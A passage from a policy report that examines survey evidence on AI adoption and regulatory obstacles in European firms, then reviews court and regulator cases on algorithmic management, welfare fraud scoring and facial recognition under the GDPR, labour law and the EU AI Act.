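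Firms most often use the technology for customer service (47%), followed by monitoring performance and productivity (36%) and logistics, planning and staff scheduling (30%). EUbusiness presents these as shares of all the firms interviewed, but that can't be right if only 42% of firms use the technology. They are probably shares of the firms that use it. If so, about 15% of small and mid-sized firms use it to monitor performance and productivity.

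Most companies (90%) said that people make the decisions, and EUbusiness reports that only 2% of decisions are fully automated. These answers probably understate how often Article 22 of the GDPR applies. A recruiter who reads only the top of a ranked list would naturally say that a person decides, but under the SCHUFA judgment the ranking itself may count as an automated decision about the other applicants.

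In German surveys, the reported share of firms using AI depends heavily on whom researchers ask. For 2025, Destatis found that 26% of firms with at least 10 employees used AI, while Bitkom's *Künstliche Intelligenz in Deutschland* (2026) found 36% among firms with at least 20. IAB's *Generative KI in deutschen Betrieben* (2026) reports 24%, but it covers only generative AI and counts individual workplaces. *Artificial intelligence is becoming increasingly important for SMEs* (Nemitz, 2026) reports about 20% of small and mid-sized firms, based on a panel run by the state development bank KfW. *KI in der Ausbildung bereits häufig im Einsatz* (Risius and Hornickel, 2026) reports almost 50%, based on answers from personnel managers at 866 firms.

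By 2026 the gap between the official and industry figures had doubled. Bitkom's *Erstmals nutzt die Mehrheit der Unternehmen KI* (2026) put the share of German firms using AI at 57%, 20 points above the official Destatis figure. Bitkom leaves out firms with 10 to 19 employees, which use less AI, but I doubt this explains all the difference.

### Europe and the United States

Comparisons with the United States are even more sensitive to wording. When surveyed, 7% of American firms say they use AI to produce goods or services, but 17% say they use it in at least one business function. Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, gives these figures as an example of why estimates vary so widely. Eurostat asks about a list of technologies, whatever the firm uses them for, so its 20% is more comparable to the 17%. On that comparison European firms are not behind, although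 the two surveys may cover different years and firm sizes.

The OECD asked managers in several countries the same survey questions about algorithmic management software, with and without AI. About 90% of American managers said their firm used at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain. European rules may account for some of that gap, but other factors clearly matter too, since only 40% of managers in Japan reported using such tools and Japan has no law like the AI Act.

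### What firms say holds them back

According to Eurostat, 86% of firms that did not use AI in 2025 had never considered using it. Among those that had, 70% cited a lack of expertise as a reason for not using it, and 54% cited unclear legal consequences.

Legal uncertainty deterred 54% of the firms that considered AI and did not use it. The deterred firms are 8% of all firms without AI and about 6% of all firms, so the effect looks much smaller when measured against a wider group.

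The table compares Eurostat's results for firms that considered AI with results from the Eurobarometer and from Bitkom, which surveyed 604 German firms by telephone in the summer of 2025. Firms could name several obstacles. The Bitkom shares for non-users are approximate because they are derived from its published figures for all firms and for AI users. The Eurostat figures for data and cost are also approximate because they come from rounded percentages.

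| Obstacle | Eurostat 2025, considered AI but do not use it | Eurobarometer 2026, small and mid-sized firms | Bitkom 2025, AI users | Bitkom 2025, non-users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of expertise | 70% | 48% | 34% | 64% |
| Legal uncertainty | 54% | 49% | 53% | 53% |
| Data protection | 53% | – | 54% | 45% |
| Lack of suitable data | 43% | – | 11% | 31% |
| Cost | 36% | 50% | 28% | 40% |

Legal uncertainty ranks near the top of the obstacles to using AI that firms report in these surveys. It comes second to a lack of expertise in Eurostat's figures, while in the Eurobarometer cost, legal uncertainty and a lack of expertise are nearly level. Critics of the Act are right that the concern is common among firms that think seriously about AI. There is less support for calling it the main obstacle, since a lack of expertise matters more to firms that have not yet started using AI.

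In the German survey, the difference between AI users and non-users is more informative than the ranking. Non-users are almost twice as likely to cite a lack of expertise, which suggests that it keeps firms from starting, or at least that firms with the right staff start first. Both groups cite legal uncertainty equally often. If it largely determined which firms adopted AI, non-users would probably cite it more often. However, firms learn about legal problems by using AI, which complicates this inference. Users cite data protection and employee resistance more often than non-users do.

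Most firms in the survey that use AI use it for tasks that the AI Act regulates lightly. Among these users, 88% use it for customer contact and 57% for marketing and communication, but only 14% use it in the personnel department. Those 14% make up about 5% of all firms, while 53% complain of legal uncertainty. So the high-risk duties for hiring software cannot directly affect most of the firms that complain, and the GDPR is a likelier source of their difficulties. Some firms may have avoided AI in hiring because of the Act, but the survey can't show how many. The 14% also represents only about 30 companies.

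Large firms are slightly more likely than medium-sized ones to cite legal worries as a reason for not using AI. *Why European businesses are not using AI tools* (Markeviciute, 2026) uses Eurostat data to show that 8.1% of firms with more than 250 employees cited unclear legal consequences, compared with 7.5% of those with 50 to 249. For data protection, the figures were 9.3% and 8.0%, while the shares citing cost were nearly the same. This doesn't fit easily with the prediction that legal burdens deter smaller firms most. Large firms may have studied the question more closely, with lawyers to point out the risks.

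Similarly, firms report more obstacles in some countries where AI use is high. Among Austrian firms that don't use AI, 11% cite legal uncertainty, compared with 8% across the EU, and 15% cite a lack of expertise, compared with 10%. Yet 30% of Austrian firms use AI, about one and a half times the EU share. Medium-sized firms in Denmark and Finland are among the most likely to report a lack of expertise, although those countries lead in AI use. In Bulgaria, where AI use is among the lowest, only 5% of firms had considered AI without using it, compared with 11% in the EU. Firms report obstacles once they have tried to adopt AI, so a country with many complaints may just have many firms that tried.

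Among EU firms that considered AI but did not use it, the share citing legal uncertainty rose from 52.5% in 2024 to 53.6% in 2025. The AI Act entered into force between the two surveys, but this small rise does not suggest that it had a sudden effect. Concern about data protection rose more, by almost four points, although the GDPR had by then applied for seven years. Firms already knew in early 2024 that the Act was coming, however, so the 2024 figure may include some of their worry about it.

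### Where independent and industry surveys disagree

In some surveys, firms without AI mainly say they see no use for it. In the German state of Baden-Württemberg, workplaces that neither used AI nor planned to use it gave a lack of applications as their main reason, according to the research institute IAW (2026). They also cited a lack of knowledge, incompatible processes, legal uncertainty and data protection. In a survey of Austrian information and consulting firms, KMU Forschung Austria (2026) found that 52% of those not using AI saw no relevance or application for it, and 30% had not looked into the subject.

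The AI Council at BCCI drew the opposite conclusion from Eurostat's data, arguing that most firms do not reject AI on its merits, since only 18% called it useless. But that figure covers only firms that had considered AI, and a firm that sees no use for it is unlikely to have done so. A plumbing company that has never thought about AI counts as having no application for it in the Austrian and Baden-Württemberg surveys, but in Eurostat's it is among the 86% that give no reason. The surveys are compatible, and together they suggest that simpler rules would make little immediate difference to most non-users.

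Who runs a survey also affects which obstacles it emphasises. Bitkom offered separate answers for legal hurdles, data protection and future legal restrictions, and 56% of all the firms it surveyed agreed that the AI Act brings German companies more disadvantages than advantages. The OECD's *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (2026) names time, maintenance costs and skills as the main obstacles for small firms. Its question covered digital tools in general, for which AI law matters less. Its sample of over 2,000 firms in 12 countries was also not representative, as Portugal Global (2026) notes.

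Some industry surveys are weaker than others. Bitkom's sample represents German firms with at least 20 employees, whether or not they belong to the association. Other associations' results depend more on which firms reply. In *AI Survey 2026* (2026), by Luxembourg's industry federation FEDIL, firms with up to 50 employees made up 53% of respondents, up from 32% a year earlier. FEDIL advises caution when comparing the two years. A fall in reported AI use could mean only that more small firms had answered.

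On legal uncertainty, Eurostat's official figure for firms that considered AI is almost the same as the figure from Bitkom's industry survey. Official and industry surveys differ more on how many firms use AI and on what the complaints imply. In Bitkom's 2026 survey, a growing number of German firms felt that EU regulation was slowing them down, according to dpa-AFX's *Mehrheit der Unternehmen nutzt KI* (2026), while the share using AI had almost tripled in two years. The firms may be right that they would have moved faster, but complaints and adoption rose together, so the number of complaints is a poor guide to how much AI firms forgo.

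### How far firms have prepared

Among the German firms that expected the AI Act to affect them, 93% told Bitkom that implementing it would take a fairly or very large effort. They answered in the summer of 2025, when the high-risk duties were still due to start a year later. Like the cost models, their answers are forecasts, made before any firm had done the work.

At that point, only 23% of firms had rules for using generative AI, although 31% planned to introduce some, and 43% offered no AI training. Almost two thirds of the firms surveyed said they did not use AI, so those offering no training were not necessarily breaking the AI Act's literacy duty.

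Some employers do not know which AI tools their staff use. In Bitkom's survey, 8% said that employees commonly used generative AI which the company had not provided, twice as many as in 2024. Another 17% knew of isolated cases, and a further 17% suspected such use. This makes compliance harder than it appears from the legal texts, because an employer can't inform a works council about a tool, or keep its logs, if a team leader uses a private chatbot account to compare job applications.

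Ettinger (2025) interviewed 16 experts, mostly people who plan or govern IT systems in large organisations, for *Enterprise Architecture as a Dynamic Capability for Scalable and Sustainable Generative AI*. Ettinger found that companies struggled to balance innovation with compliance and that many had weak control over their data. The AI Act adds to the problem for those firms, because they cannot check the data in a system or assign somebody to oversee it without first knowing which systems and data they have.

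These interviews are weak evidence about the typical European firm, because they took place in late 2024 and Ettinger worked for a company that sells IT management software. The study also illustrates how unclear the Act's scope was to practitioners. It describes enforcement in 2026 as applying "regardless of an organisation's risk level or type", although the Act leaves most AI systems almost unregulated.

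### What workers and managers report

In 2024 and 2025 the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, surveyed more than 70,000 workers in all member states. Nine in ten relied on digital tools and nearly a third used AI chatbots, mostly for writing and translation, according to Digital Watch's *Most EU workers now rely on digital tools and AI*. This is compatible with Eurostat's finding that only a fifth of firms use AI, because a car maker with 50,000 employees counts as one firm and workers may use chatbots their employer has not approved. The European Data Portal reports that about a fifth of people aged 25 to 64 use generative AI for work, a lower figure than the survey's, but that age group includes people without a job.

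Workers' experience of monitoring is less positive than their use of chatbots might suggest. Presenting the same survey, the European Commission (2025) noted that monitoring and management technologies can increase stress and reduce autonomy, particularly in transport and mining. Aloisi and De Stefano report that Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, linked algorithmic monitoring of performance to more job strain, exhaustion and conflict between work and family.

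Employers are more optimistic. In the Eurobarometer, 75% of companies expected AI and algorithmic management to improve the quality of jobs, but 49% said they did not trust such systems with decisions about staff. This distrust supports the case of the AI Act's defenders, who expect legal guarantees to increase trust, but the companies did not say whether such guarantees would change their minds.

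Managers in the OECD's survey often said that the software improved their decisions, but some worried that nobody was clearly accountable for it, that they could not follow its logic or that it did too little to protect workers' health. The AI Act's rules on human oversight and documentation address problems like the first two, but they will not help with most of the tools in the survey, which are not AI.

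Eurofound's results cover the workers the planned Quality Jobs Act is meant to protect. They would strongly support the Act if monitoring software caused the strain these workers report, but the jobs themselves may also contribute. Employers may install monitoring mainly in jobs that were already exhausting, such as those in call centres and warehouses. Monitored workers would then report more strain even if the software did no harm. Only studies that follow the same workers before and after monitoring begins, or that introduce it at random, can separate the effect of the software from that of the job.

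## Court and regulator cases about AI at work

A court or regulator has to establish what software did before ruling on it, whereas surveys collect what firms and workers say about it. Decided cases are therefore good evidence of how a rule works once somebody enforces it, but they can't show how many employers complied unprompted or dropped a tool to avoid a dispute. They are also an uneven sample, because authorities often investigate what journalists or unions have already exposed. Some of the software in these cases probably doesn't count as AI, but the rulings still show how judges treat automated management.

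### Riders and drivers

Foodinho runs the delivery service Glovo in Italy and uses algorithms to handle riders' bookings and assign their orders. In June 2021 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, fined the company €2.6 million in its first decision about riders. It also ordered Foodinho to change how it processed riders' data and to check its algorithms for discrimination, according to Wikilabour's *Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, Ordinanza ingiunzione 10 giugno 2021* (2021).

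In November 2024 the Garante fined Foodinho again, for €5 million, in a case concerning more than 35,000 riders. Until August 2023 the app had recorded riders' locations even when they were off duty and had closed it, according to Centro Diritti Umani's *The Privacy Supervisor sanctions Foodinho for personal data breaches*. Enforcement Tracker's *Foodinho Srl* lists Article 22(3) of the GDPR among the provisions breached, which gives people the right to human intervention in an automated decision and the right to contest it. Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* (2024) records that Foodinho had to prevent discriminatory use of customer ratings and comply with Italian labour law on remote monitoring.

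The off-duty tracking continued for two years after the first fine. Such breaches are also hard to detect. Campaigners had taken the app apart and found that it sent riders' data to undisclosed third parties, and the Garante's investigation confirmed their findings, according to EDRi's *Italian DPA’s €5M fine against Glovo marks milestone for workers’ rights*. EDRi notes that authorities in other member states could use the Italian investigation but do not have to.

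In the Netherlands, drivers sued the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had accused some of them of fraud and closed their accounts without personal contact, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a case summary. Those drivers used the GDPR to demand the data and reasoning behind the decision. In related cases, drivers asked how Uber matched them with passengers and set prices, and how Ola calculated a "fraud probability score" for each driver.

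The drivers had their first, partial success in March 2021, when the Amsterdam District Court ordered Ola to explain the logic of a fully automated decision. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) called this the first time a Dutch court had recognised such a right. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal went further and found that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic part in closing the accounts, so the closures counted as automated decisions. The law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reads the ruling as guidance on what genuine human involvement requires. The ruling came eight months before the SCHUFA judgment and creates a similar risk for employers whose recruiters merely confirm what a ranking tool suggests.

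The Court of Appeal also held that Uber could not use trade secrecy to withhold information the drivers needed to understand the decisions. Uber still did not comply, and in October 2023 a court ordered it to pay the drivers €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). The drivers had sued for information, so even a complete victory would not have recovered their lost income.

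### Amazon's warehouse scanners

In December 2023 CNIL, the French data protection authority, fined Amazon France Logistique €32 million under the GDPR. The company, which runs Amazon's large French warehouses, gives each worker a scanner and uses the scans to track quality, productivity and inactivity. The scanner reports anyone idle for ten minutes. CNIL had investigated after press reports and received complaints from employees.

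CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) explains that it considered three indicators illegal:

- "Stow machine gun" signalled an error if a worker scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one.
- "Idle time" signalled that a scanner had been inactive for ten minutes or more.
- "Latency under ten minutes" signalled interruptions of one to ten minutes.

An employer can process personal data without consent if it has a legitimate interest that outweighs the intrusion. CNIL accepted that Amazon needed to monitor closely how goods were handled, but found that the company already had enough other data to do so. These indicators meant that workers might have to justify even a very short break. CNIL also objected that Amazon kept every worker's detailed results for 31 days, when weekly totals would have been enough to plan shifts and appraise staff.

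Amazon appealed to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which ruled in December 2025 that all three indicators were lawful. It cut the fine to €15 million, according to ACA-Europe's *Aperçu des mois de décembre 2025 et janvier 2026* (2026). PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring* reports the court's reasoning that the speed indicator was there to catch storage errors and did not force anyone to work at a particular pace. The court considered ten minutes without a scan long enough to justify a signal. It also found that the latency indicator covered only the minutes just before and after scheduled breaks, a narrower description than CNIL had given.

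The 31-day storage remained illegal because Amazon could not show why it needed each indicator for that long. The company therefore has to store less, but it can keep measuring the same pauses. This strongly supports Aloisi and De Stefano's argument that data protection law addresses the wrong problem. The judges considered workers' health and safety when they weighed the interests and still allowed the ten-minute alert. A worker who objects to the pace of work, or to a supervisor asking about every long pause, gains very little from a shorter storage period.

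### AI tools and works councils

In France, disputes over workplace AI have mostly been about whether the employer consulted its staff committee first. The leading case began in January 2024, when the insurer MetLife (Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre, *Metlife Europe Designated Activity Company*, 2025) presented several AI applications to its committee. The committee repeatedly asked for a consultation, but MetLife thought it only had to inform the committee. The committee sued in June, and MetLife opened a consultation in September, when some staff were already using the tools.

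MetLife argued that it was only running a pilot. On 14 February 2025 the court in Nanterre, near Paris, ruled that the pilot was already a first stage of deployment and suspended the tools until the consultation ended, according to *Quand le CSE stoppe le déploiement de l’IA* by the law firm CMS. Another law firm, Ogletree Deakins, reports that the company was also fined.

The committee did not have to prove that the tools had harmed anyone. France's highest civil court had held in November 2024 that failing to hold a compulsory consultation is in itself a "manifestly unlawful disturbance", which an urgent-applications judge can stop. Under the Cour de cassation's *Soc. 27 nov. 2024, F-B, n° 23-13.806* (2024), the judge can also order the employer to convene the committee by a set date.

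Several similar rulings followed, all in urgent proceedings.

| Date | Court | Software | Did the employer have to consult? |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Nanterre | Several AI tools at MetLife | Yes |
| July 2025 | Créteil | Generative AI at two magazine publishers | Yes |
| September 2025 | Paris | New version of a personnel chatbot | No |
| January 2026 | Nanterre | Skills software at CS Group | Yes |
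| February 2026 | Paris | Microsoft's Copilot 365 assistant | No |

CS Group, a technology company, wanted to replace a program in which employees recorded their skills and generated CVs. The court accepted that the old program already contained AI and that the new ones did not do substantially more. It still required a consultation, because the company would extend the software to all employees and use its data in annual appraisals, according to CMS's *Déploiement de l’IA*. CMS finds some of the reasoning in these cases legally debatable, because the Labour Code refers to the introduction of "new technologies" and this one was hardly new.

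The results are more consistent when compared by what the software does to people's work. A skills record that managers use in appraisals can affect a career. *Le tribunal dit stop au déploiement de l'Intelligence artificielle générative*, from the journalists' union SNJ, reports that the Créteil court found generative AI likely to affect the working conditions of press employees at the magazine publishers. A general assistant such as Copilot need not have a comparable effect, and CMS's *Copilot 365 n’est pas un projet important* reports that the Paris court did not consider its introduction an important project. None of these orders is from an appeal court, and another judge could see Copilot differently.

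The rules for testing a tool are also unsettled. A committee can give a better opinion once it has seen trial results, but the trial itself may require a consultation. The legal journal Semaine sociale Lamy (2025) identifies this as the central issue in the MetLife case. That ruling concerned tools that had been in use for months, so it does not settle whether a very short test with a few volunteers needs a consultation.

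Works councils in Germany have stronger rights, but the best-known German ruling on AI went against one. An employer published guidelines that let staff use ChatGPT at work through a browser, with private accounts they paid for themselves. The group works council asked the Hamburg labour court to make the employer block ChatGPT and forbid its use, but the court refused in January 2024.

Schulke and Papke explain in *Germany* that the council had a right of co-determination only if the employer could use the software to monitor staff. The employer could not see into private accounts. It could see browser records, but it already had an agreement with the council about browsers. The court also treated the guidelines as rules about how people do their work, on which the council has no veto. The employer still had to inform and consult the council about AI, but a breach of that duty would not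 have justified an injunction.

The ruling depends on staff using private accounts, and Schulke and Papke expect a different assessment if the employer provides company accounts. This gives employers an incentive to rely on private accounts, since they can then avoid negotiating with the works council, but they also cannot see what staff enter or which decisions they base on the answers. That would make it hard to keep logs or supervise the system if a team leader began ranking job applicants with ChatGPT.

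### The ban on emotion recognition

As of early December 2026, no authority was known to have fined an employer under the AI Act's ban on emotion recognition at work. The closest case is the Garante's May 2026 warning to Myndoor, an Italian start-up. Myndoor sells a plug-in for the chat programs Slack and Microsoft Teams that estimates employees' stress from the messages they write. Employees choose whether to activate it, and their employer can receive a weekly report on the workforce if at least ten people use it.

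Inspectors visited Myndoor in June 2025 after press reports about its plug-in. The company then rebuilt the system and told the Garante in December that the plug-in now ran on anonymous identifiers. Only one client had ever received a report, and the Garante found no proof that this client could identify anyone. But it could not rule out that a future client, such as a small firm, might work out who was stressed. It warned Myndoor to ensure that employers could not obtain such information even indirectly, according to PPC Land's *Italy warns AI startup Slack stress-detection plug-in may violate two EU laws* (2026).

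The Garante cited the AI Act's ban in its reasoning, but it used its powers under the GDPR, and its formal warning concerned breaches of the GDPR and Italian privacy law. Italian privacy law incorporates a rule from the Workers' Statute of 1970 that forbids employers from investigating matters irrelevant to a worker's professional aptitude, so an Italian employer would probably have had no right to the stress data even without the AI Act. The same rule appears in Garante Privacy, a decision of February 2026 about another employer.

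Even so, the warning could affect how authorities interpret the ban. The Garante applied the ban's reasoning to chat messages, although the Commission's non-binding guidelines exclude written text from the ban. A company that relied on the guidelines could therefore face regulatory action in Italy.

Denmark has gone further in supervising the ban. Its Agency for Digital Government (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen), which is responsible for the workplace ban, announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) that it had completed its first inspections for prohibited AI practices, which covered telemarketing among other sectors. Call centres are an obvious place to look for software that tries to detect boredom or anger in employees' voices.

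The lack of fines probably has several causes. The Commission says enforcement of the ban began only in August 2026, and many countries were slow to set up their authorities. In July 2026 the Italian government was still drafting a decree on its authorities' powers and consulting the Garante about it (Garante Privacy, 2026). Employees may also not know that a program is estimating their mood, which makes them unlikely to complain. A complaint about a biased hiring tool cannot yet rely on the high-risk duties, because those have been postponed.

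Another possibility is that the ban worked, because sellers removed emotion recognition from their products before it took effect. But widespread undetected breaches could also explain the absence of cases. Inspecting randomly chosen employers could show which explanation is right.

### Which laws have done the work

So far, data protection and labour law have done nearly all the work. The AI Act's late start explains only part of this. Even if all its duties had applied from the beginning, they would have missed much of the software in these cases:

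- Foodinho, Uber and Ola used software to allocate work or evaluate drivers and riders, so their systems would probably have been high-risk if they counted as AI.
- CS Group's skills software might have been high-risk too, because managers were to use its data in appraisals.
- Amazon's three indicators followed fixed time limits, so they would probably have fallen outside the Act's definition of AI.
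- MetLife's tools included Synthesia, which generates videos, and Finovox, which detects forged documents. The Act imposes few duties on such uses.
- ChatGPT does not become high-risk just because an employee uses it to draft a letter.

The French Labour Code gives workers' representatives a right to be heard before an employer proceeds with an AI system, whatever its risk class. Article 26 of the AI Act requires the employer only to inform them, and only about high-risk systems, so the Act also would not have given MetLife's staff committee what it won in court.

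The Act's main contribution would have been to require checks earlier. The Garante ordered Foodinho to check its algorithms for discrimination only after riders had worked under them. The high-risk rules would have required the company that built the algorithms to examine its data for bias before putting them into use. The decided cases cannot show whether such checks prevent discrimination, because no company has yet had to carry them out under the Act.

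Data protection authorities are also more used to dealing with employers. Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines, lists 213 in employment, though that is only 7% of the total. In 2025 CNIL punished 16 organisations for filming their employees unlawfully, according to its *Sanctions and corrective measures* (2026). Most employers risk far less than Amazon did. CNIL's fines that year came to €486.8 million, but two cookie cases accounted for €475 million, so the remaining fines totalled less than €12 million. Denmark's data protection authority made new technologies for monitoring and control, including AI-based ones, a priority for 2026, according to the law firm NJORD's *The Danish Data Protection Agency steps up supervision of employee monitoring*.

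### Consultations that delay tools and fines that come late

Employers complain that consultation delays deployment, and the French cases confirm it, but the delay need not be long. A legal note for employers, Mondaq's *Employers anticipate the need for prior consultation*, puts the likely delay at one or two months, the time a committee normally has to give its opinion.

MetLife lost much more time. A judge ordered it to switch the tools off thirteen months after it had presented the project. MetLife caused much of the delay itself, because for eight of those months it did not open the consultation the committee was asking for. But by the time of the order, the consultation had lasted more than four months, partly because the committee wanted more documents and more time. Employers are right that they can't rely on the normal period as a maximum once the two sides are in dispute.

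The unclear boundary also has effects that do not appear in court records. An employer that consults unnecessarily loses a month or two, but one that wrongly skips consultation can lose a year and pay a penalty. Cautious employers will therefore consult about tools that a court might have exempted, and some will postpone or abandon those tools. Delays may be longer in Germany, where the works council must agree rather than just give an opinion. The Hamburg case is no guide to how much longer, because the council there had no right of co-determination.

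Unions, by contrast, complain that cases take years and that penalties come after the harm is done. The table compares how long some proceedings took. The Hamburg figure is a maximum because the case number gives only the year the council applied, 2024.

| Case | Period | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon France Logistique | First inspections to final ruling | 6 years 1 month |
| Uber drivers in Amsterdam | First judgment to penalty for non-compliance | 2 years 7 months |
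| Myndoor | Inspections to warning | 11 months |
| MetLife | Committee's first lawsuit to suspension | 8 months |
| CS Group | Summons to ruling | 10 weeks |
| ChatGPT in Hamburg | Application to ruling | At most 16 days |

The unions' complaint about delay is well founded for data protection cases. CNIL fined Amazon four years after inspecting its warehouses, and the appeal took two more years. Labour courts are much faster because they mostly have to decide whether the employer followed a procedure. A lawsuit can also have an effect before the judgment. For example, CS Group paused its new software while awaiting the ruling, according to Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre (2026).

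However, the faster route gives French employees weaker protection. Once the consultation is over, the employer can introduce the tool unchanged, even if the committee opposes it. A data protection authority can forbid the practice, as the Garante could have done with Myndoor's reports if it had found a breach. Employees who want to limit how employers use software on them therefore usually depend on the slower procedure.

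Fines also do little for the people affected. Foodinho's €5 million fine comes to about €143 per rider, but the riders receive none of it. Uber's penalty for non-compliance, by contrast, went to its drivers. The Myndoor warning carried no fine, but it came when only one employer had received a stress report, early enough to protect employees of other employers.

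## Enforcement in public services, policing and against model makers

Fines put less pressure on public bodies than on employers, because the money comes from taxpayers and normally returns to the treasury. Courts and data protection authorities have still decided important cases about software in welfare offices and police forces, all under laws other than the AI Act. Enforcement of the Act has focused on the companies that make the largest AI models.

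### The Dutch welfare cases

The Dutch tax administration, which also pays childcare benefits, wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, mostly between 2005 and 2019. It demanded back a whole year's benefit for a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, which left many families with debts of tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 a model trained on past cases scored applications for risk, and officials examined those with the highest scores. One of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International found in 2021 that officials received no explanation of why an application had scored high. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

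In December 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for keeping data it no longer needed on the dual nationality of about 1.4 million people, and for using nationality in the risk model and in its search for organised fraud. In April 2022 the authority fined it another €3.7 million for a separate blacklist of about 270,000 suspected fraudsters. Together, the fines equal the basic compensation for 215 families, at €30,000 each. Journalists, lawyers and members of parliament did far more than the regulator to win that compensation.

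The model was only part of the problem. Officials and courts also read the benefits law as requiring full repayment even for small errors, and the highest administrative court did not abandon that reading until October 2019. The AI Act's bias checks would not have changed the repayment rule.

In another Dutch case, a court stopped a system without establishing whether it had harmed anyone. System Risk Indication (SyRI) let authorities combine up to 17 categories of data, including tax, benefits and housing records, to find residents who might be committing fraud. They used it in poorer neighbourhoods. Civil liberties groups and the trade union federation FNV sued the state, and on 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights.

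The court accepted that the state may use new technology against fraud. But the state would not disclose the risk model or its indicators, so neither the residents nor the judges could check how it worked. The court could not tell whether SyRI discriminated, and it treated that uncertainty as part of the problem. The state did not appeal.

Software can discriminate without machine learning. DUO, the agency that pays Dutch student grants, gave more money to students who lived away from their parents, and used a short list of criteria to decide whose address to check. It gave higher risk scores to students in vocational education, younger students and those who lived close to their parents. Students with a migration background matched these criteria more often, so DUO checked them more often. In November 2024 the government set aside €61 million to compensate more than 10,000 students. Like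 Amazon's warehouse indicators, DUO's criteria would probably fall outside the AI Act's definition of AI.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam knew about these scandals when it built Smart Check, a model for flagging income support applications for closer review. MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw published an account of the project in June 2025. The developers left out nationality, gender and age, and chose a type of model whose calculations people can inspect. They also consulted outside experts and a council of welfare clients, which opposed the project.

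The developers trained Smart Check on about 3,400 past investigations. The first version wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than others, so the developers gave some past cases more weight and others less. This reduced the difference in tests on old data. In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on new applications for three months, and this time it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also did little better than caseworkers at finding errors. The city dropped it after spending about €500,000.

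Part of the reversal could be chance, because a three-month pilot produces few investigated cases for each group. Even so, the result raises doubts about the AI Act's heavy reliance on checks before use. Amsterdam did most of what the Act will require of a provider, but its tests on old data did not predict how the model would treat new applicants. The city found the problem only because it kept measuring during the pilot. The Act requires providers to monitor systems after release, but a city with less political interest in fairness could measure less often or interpret the results more leniently.

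Mathematics also limits what any correction can achieve. Suppose 10% of applications from one group contain a serious error, and 5% from another. In each group, a model finds 70% of the errors and wrongly flags 10% of the correct applications, so it treats the groups equally by these measures.

| Per 1,000 applications | Group with 10% errors | Group with 5% errors |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 70 | 35 |
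| Wrongly flagged | 90 | 95 |
| Share of flagged applicants wrongly flagged | 56% | 73% |

A flagged applicant from the second group is much more likely to be innocent. The city could equalise the share of flagged applicants who are innocent, but other error rates would then differ between the groups. The AI Act requires providers to look for bias but does not specify which of these measures to use, so standards bodies, or each provider, will have to make what is really a political decision.

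### Access to the code in Spain

Spain's Supreme Court has gone further than the AI Act in opening public software to inspection. Electricity companies use a government program called BOSCO to check whether a household qualifies for a discount on its bill. Civio, a foundation that monitors public administration, found that the program was refusing people who were entitled to the discount. In 2018, Civio asked the government for the source code. The government refused, citing intellectual property and security, and two lower courts upheld the refusal.

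On 11 September 2025 the Supreme Court ordered the government to hand over the code. It reasoned that citizens must be able to check software that decides whether they receive a public benefit, and that neither copyright nor a general worry about security outweighed that need. Outside experts who read the code might also find weaknesses that its owners had missed.

BOSCO also applies fixed rules, so the Act probably does not cover it. Even for high-risk AI, the Act gives only authorities access to source code, and only when other ways of checking the system have failed. An individual can ask for an explanation of a decision, but an error in how a program applies the law affects everyone in the same situation. An outsider with access to the code could find the error before thousands of people have to complain. The ruling took seven years, however, and it rests on Spanish transparency law,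 so it does not bind other countries.

### Police and facial recognition

Data protection authorities had punished some uses of facial recognition before the AI Act banned them. In February 2021 the Swedish authority fined the national police 2.5 million kronor, about €250,000, because officers had used Clearview AI without permission. The American company's software searches a database of billions of faces collected from the internet. The Italian, Greek and French authorities each fined the company itself €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview has no office in the EU and denies that EU law applies to it. The AI Act's ban on such databases gives authorities another legal basis for fines but does not make them easier to collect.

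Enforcement is harder in Hungary because the government itself wanted to use facial recognition. In March 2025 its parliament banned assemblies that breach a law against showing homosexuality to minors, a measure aimed at the Budapest Pride march. It also allowed police to identify participants by facial recognition and fine them up to 200,000 forints, about €500. Well over 100,000 people marched that June despite the ban, though nobody knows how many others stayed at home because they feared the cameras. The police later said they would not fine those who had taken part.

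Attending a banned march is not among the serious crimes for which the AI Act permits live facial recognition, so using it to identify marchers would be illegal. But Hungarian police could argue that their use is not live because they take pictures first and compare them later. The Act's rules for searching recorded footage, which forbid untargeted use that has no link to a crime, do not apply until December 2027. Until then, people who object have to rely on data protection law and fundamental rights, unless a court finds that the police match the pictures quickly enough for it to count as live.

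The Commission said in 2025 that it was assessing the Hungarian law, and its president, Ursula von der Leyen, asked Hungary to let the march go ahead. The Commission has no power under the Act to fine a national police force. If it believes a national law breaches the Act, it must bring a case against the member state, and that case can take several years to reach the EU Court of Justice.

By early December 2026, no public body was known to have been fined under the Act's bans. Publicly known enforcement of the bans consists mainly of Denmark's first inspections and the Italian warning about software that estimates employees' stress. Authorities may be doing more than they announce. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that member states compared experiences with prohibited practices and market surveillance at a meeting in Brussels on 18 November.

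### The authorities and their staff

National authorities supervise nearly all the software in these cases. Many governments missed the August 2025 deadline for naming them, though Denmark passed its law early. Spain created a new agency for AI, while Ireland divided the work among 15 existing bodies, which know their own sectors but may have little experience with software.

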